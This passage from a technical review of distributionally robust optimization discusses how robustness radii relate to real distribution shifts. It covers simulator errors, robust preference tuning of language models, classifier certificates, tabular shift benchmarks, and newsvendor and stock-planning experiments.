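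Suppose a simulated robot slips on 2% of its steps, and a task succeeds only if the robot takes ten steps without slipping. The simulated success rate is 0.98^10, or about 82%. After a million simulated steps, the 95% upper bound on the slip rate is 2.02%, which still gives a success rate of about 82%. If the real floor is more slippery and the robot slips on 5% of its steps, the success rate is 60%. A radius calculated from the number of simulated steps would allow for almost none of this drop, because all million steps were taken on the simulator's floor.

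The usual ball also lets the adversary choose separately in every state. Suppose a slippery floor is dangerous in one corridor and a sticky floor is dangerous in another. The robust policy guards against both hazards at once, though a real floor could have only one of them. Separate choices make the equation easy to solve, but the worst case can combine errors that no single mistake in the simulator would produce.

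Sinha and colleagues ran a small test on a standard control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They trained an ordinary agent and a robust one in the same simulator, then changed the physics. With a heavier pole, a shorter pole or stronger gravity, the robust agent kept the pole up for much longer than the ordinary one, and it did no worse in the original conditions. This is good evidence that a robust penalty can help with errors in a simulator. However, the penalty did not come from an estimate of those errors, and the changes made the pole harder to balance, roughly as the adversary had done during training.

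### Preference tuning of language models

Developers tune language models on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better, but the model's later users may have different preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies both Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler balls to this problem. The practical Wasserstein version adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change. The Kullback-Leibler version gives each pair a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature that the developer sets.

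One experiment tests a change in preferences directly by labeling the training pairs with a mixture of two reward models and evaluating the tuned model under other mixtures. The robust versions lose less performance under these mixtures than the ordinary method does. The developer still has to tune the strength of the robustness, because neither formula includes the size of the future change in preferences.

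Even at a fixed temperature, the effective radius changes as the losses change. Suppose that 5% of the pairs have a loss of 2, the rest have a loss of 0.5, and τ = 1. The weights then raise the share of the high-loss pairs to 19%, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.126. If training lowers the two losses to 1 and 0.4, the same temperature raises their share only to 8.8%, and the divergence falls to 0.012. The effective radius has shrunk by about a factor of ten, although the developer's expectations about conditions after release have not changed.

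The weights also depend only on the loss, so a ball of this kind gives more weight to any pair with a high loss. Such a pair may reflect a minority's taste, or a careless rater may have reversed its label. The extra weight helps if many of these pairs reflect minority tastes and hurts if many are mislabeled.

### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO over an f-divergence ball can fail to give a robust classifier. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the adversary can raise the expected loss only by moving weight from right answers to wrong ones. How far it can raise the loss at a given radius depends on the model only through its ordinary failure rate p. For a chi-square ball, the worst-case failure rate increases with p until it reaches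 100%. The model with the lowest failure rate on the data therefore also has the lowest worst-case failure rate, as long as the radius is small enough to keep that rate below 100%. At larger radii, every model's certificate is 100%, so DRO can't distinguish between them.

When the radius is set to the true divergence, 0.2105, model A's certificate is 8.4% and model B's is 9.4%. DRO therefore picks A, as ERM does, although B would fail less often in deployment. A larger radius would not help. The ball already contains the deployment distribution and both certificates are correct, but the adversary reweights each model's own failures, and A gets the lower certificate because it has fewer of them.

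In practice, developers train with smoother losses, such as the logistic loss, and the robust model can then differ from the ordinary one. By the dual formula for f-divergence balls, DRO minimizes the average of a transformed loss that rises more steeply for badly wrong predictions. Hu and colleagues show that, under conditions on the loss, a sufficiently flexible model still predicts whichever class is more probable for each input under P_S. Linear models are less flexible and have to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others. This is consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's results for linear models with the logistic loss, where a very large ball improved accuracy on a rare class.

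Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. If it can change only the proportions of known or assumed groups, it has to raise or lower the weight of right and wrong answers in a group together. If the adversary can choose any share of hard requests between 5% and 15%, model A's worst failure rate becomes 4% and model B's becomes 3.2%, so DRO picks B. The two models are equal when 8.3% of requests are hard, so the company needs to know only whether the share is likely to go above that. The smaller set is useful because it includes the real shift but excludes the shifts that made A look better.

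### Cases that reweighting cannot supply

If users start sending requests in a language absent from the data, the new distribution lies outside every chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball, so the certificate does not cover it. Training does not help either, because every update to the model comes from the loss on an observed case, and reweighting those losses adds no information about the new language.

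A Wasserstein ball can contain new cases, but the adversary creates them by moving observed ones, and how far each move counts depends on the analyst's measure of distance. Small changes to the pixels of a summer photograph do not turn it into one taken in snow. A ball large enough to include the snowy pictures also includes a vast number of images that no camera would produce, and the model must then be robust to those too.

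Li and colleagues also note in an appendix that if the real shift lies in the worst-case direction, their bound favours DRO over robust satisficing even when the radius is too large or somewhat too small. They warn against concluding that a larger radius is safer, because real shifts often lie in other directions, and DRO then sacrifices performance to protect against distributions that do not occur.

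### Benchmarks on census and traffic data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 22 learning methods, including five forms of DRO, on shifts in five datasets of census and traffic records. For each change of place or time, they split the loss of accuracy into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a new relation between inputs and outcomes. To do this, they compared the old and new relations on a common set of inputs, giving most weight to inputs that occur in both settings.

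| Prediction task | Change from training to deployment | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to a new relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
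| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The falls are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last row is a shift that Liu and colleagues constructed themselves, because they found few natural shifts that consisted mainly of new inputs. Among 169 pairs of places or times in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, they attribute most of the fall to a new relation in at least 80%. (They give both 80% and 87%.)

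The R² column shows how well a model's accuracy on the training side predicts its accuracy on the deployment side, across all the methods and settings tested. Where only the inputs changed, the best models in training were mostly the best in deployment too, so cross-validation on training data would have been a reasonable way to choose a model. For severe accidents, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon.

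Other evidence is more favorable to ordinary validation. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 types of model, including DRO methods, on 15 tasks and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy with and without shift. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.66, closer to the bottom rows of the table than to the top ones. The two results are compatible if the benchmarks contain different mixtures of shifts, but an analyst who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect cannot tell which result applies.

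Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of every method on each task and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training distribution. The DRO methods were competitive in the settings for Hawaii, Bogotá and older people, but not in the other four, and their accuracy varied greatly across configurations. The decision-tree methods did well in six of the seven settings. They lost about as much accuracy as the others when the distribution changed, so their advantage probably came from fitting the training distribution better.

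This comparison isn't entirely fair to DRO. The DRO methods used a neural network as the underlying model, while many of the other methods used XGBoost, which usually does better on this kind of data. Some of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from the choice of underlying model. The scores also measure predictions, so they don't show whether a certificate at any particular radius would have held.

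For the move from California to Puerto Rico, they also tried other ways to choose the configuration. Selecting for the worst-off group in the training data, or for equal performance across groups, made little difference. Selecting on validation data from Puerto Rico substantially improved the DRO methods, but it also improved the tree methods. The result is therefore evidence that deployment data helps in choosing any model, and weaker evidence about the radius in particular.

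*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, 2026), an enlarged version of the study, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It concludes that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the underlying model and the tuning procedure affect performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or radius does. This is the strongest evidence against expecting much from DRO on tabular data. The evidence concerns average performance on particular shifts, whereas DRO promises only the best worst-case performance. But users who adopt DRO to get better predictions after a shift usually care about that average.

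Knowing the cause of the shift helped far more. In the income task, Liu and colleagues noticed that the relation had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. They guessed that language was the reason and added a variable for English proficiency from the census records. The drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

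They also compared two ways of choosing 250 new cases to add. Adding cases from the group whose incomes had changed most improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding cases chosen at random. They present this as a preliminary illustration. It suggests how to collect data once a shift is under way, but an analyst without deployment data can't use it to identify the group.

### Tests in which robustness helped

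*Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests robust methods on a small regression problem. The task is to choose ten numbers θ that make ‖(A₀ + ξA₁)θ − b‖² small, where A₀, A₁ and b are fixed and ξ is an uncertain number. At test time, ξ is uniform between −0.5(1 + Δ) and 0.5(1 + Δ), with Δ ranging from 0 to 10. The paper uses the same robustness settings for every Δ and finds that all the robust methods have a much lower test loss than ERM.

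It is easy to see why robustness suits this test. Since ξ averages zero, the expected loss is

‖A₀θ − b‖² + (variance of ξ) × ‖A₁θ‖².

The shift only raises the variance, which is 121 times as large at Δ = 10 as at Δ = 0. A better decision for deployment puts more weight on the second term. An adversary that spreads out the values of ξ has the same effect in training, so almost any moderate radius moves the decision in the right direction. This success would recur in any problem where the danger is that a known quantity becomes more variable.

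Pourahmadi and colleagues found a similar benefit in scheduling power generators and staff. When the test distribution matched the training distribution, their robust rules were more cautious and could raise operating costs. Under a shift, the rules left much less demand unmet, which saved more than the extra caution cost. The different training method may explain part of this benefit, but the reduction in unmet demand also makes sense without it, because a little spare capacity is cheap compared with failing to meet demand.

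### A known distance in an unknown direction

The simulations by Li and colleagues come closest to testing a shift radius as the theory intends, because they set the radius from the size of the shift. A newsvendor sells two products, each with mean demand 50 and standard deviation 2. Each unsold unit costs 1. A missed sale costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and the newsvendor can stock at most 105 units in total. An unrestricted order-1 ball would give the same order quantities as ERM, so Li and colleagues limit the ball to normal distributions with the same spread and a different mean.

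In the first experiment, the newsvendor knows how far the mean will move but not in which direction. The experiment used 500 random directions for each distance and set the radius equal to that distance. DRO generally had lower losses than ERM, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift, but it did worse in some directions. Robust satisficing, with its target loss calculated from the same distance, did worse than ERM overall.

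The costs explain the pattern. The best orders for the training distribution are about 51.4 and 51.9 units, so the newsvendor has fewer than two units of capacity to spare. Beyond that, extra stock of one product must replace stock of the other. DRO favours the second product because missing a sale of it costs more. Consider the effect of replacing one unit of the first product with one of the second:

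- If only the second product runs short, the newsvendor saves 5 + 1 = 6.
- If both run short, the saving is 5 − 3 = 2.
- If only the first product runs short, the change costs 3 + 1 = 4.

DRO's gains are larger than its losses, so it does better on average over many random directions even though it prepares for only one. A newsvendor facing a single season gets only one direction, which might be one where DRO does worse.

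In the second experiment, the newsvendor knew the direction of the shift but could be wrong about its distance. The true shift was always 16 units, and the assumed distance ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both robust methods beat ERM at the smallest assumed distances, and satisficing could beat DRO. DRO did better than satisficing once the assumed distance was too large, but its losses also rose as the ball grew further. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO stayed close to ERM at small radii, sometimes slightly ahead, and became steadily worse at large ones, while satisficing deteriorated faster. So an analyst who doubled the radius to be safe would have made the decision worse in the second case, even though the ball would still have contained the deployment distribution.

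Li and colleagues used the same approach in their stock-planning problem with ten stores, where demand averages 20 units per store with a standard deviation of about 7. The true shift has length 4 across all ten stores together, so demand rises by at most 1.3 units per store on average, or about 6%. This is modest compared with the ordinary variation in demand.

An emergency unit costs 30, while the price of an advance unit varies between tests. When the assumed shift was too small, both robust methods generally had lower total costs than ERM, which orders too little for the new demand. They spent more on advance orders but saved more than that in the second stage. At larger radii, the outcome depended on the advance price. At 5 per unit, DRO soon ordered so much that almost no second-stage costs were left to save. Increasing the radius further only added unneeded stock, and DRO's total cost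 rose well above ERM's. At 20 per unit, DRO increased its orders more gradually and could end up cheaper than satisficing.

The ranking also depends on whether the planners care about average cost or cost on bad days. Satisficing generally had a lower 95th percentile of total cost than DRO at all three prices they tried, including in some settings where DRO was competitive on average. Their theory bounds expected losses and does not cover the 95th percentile.
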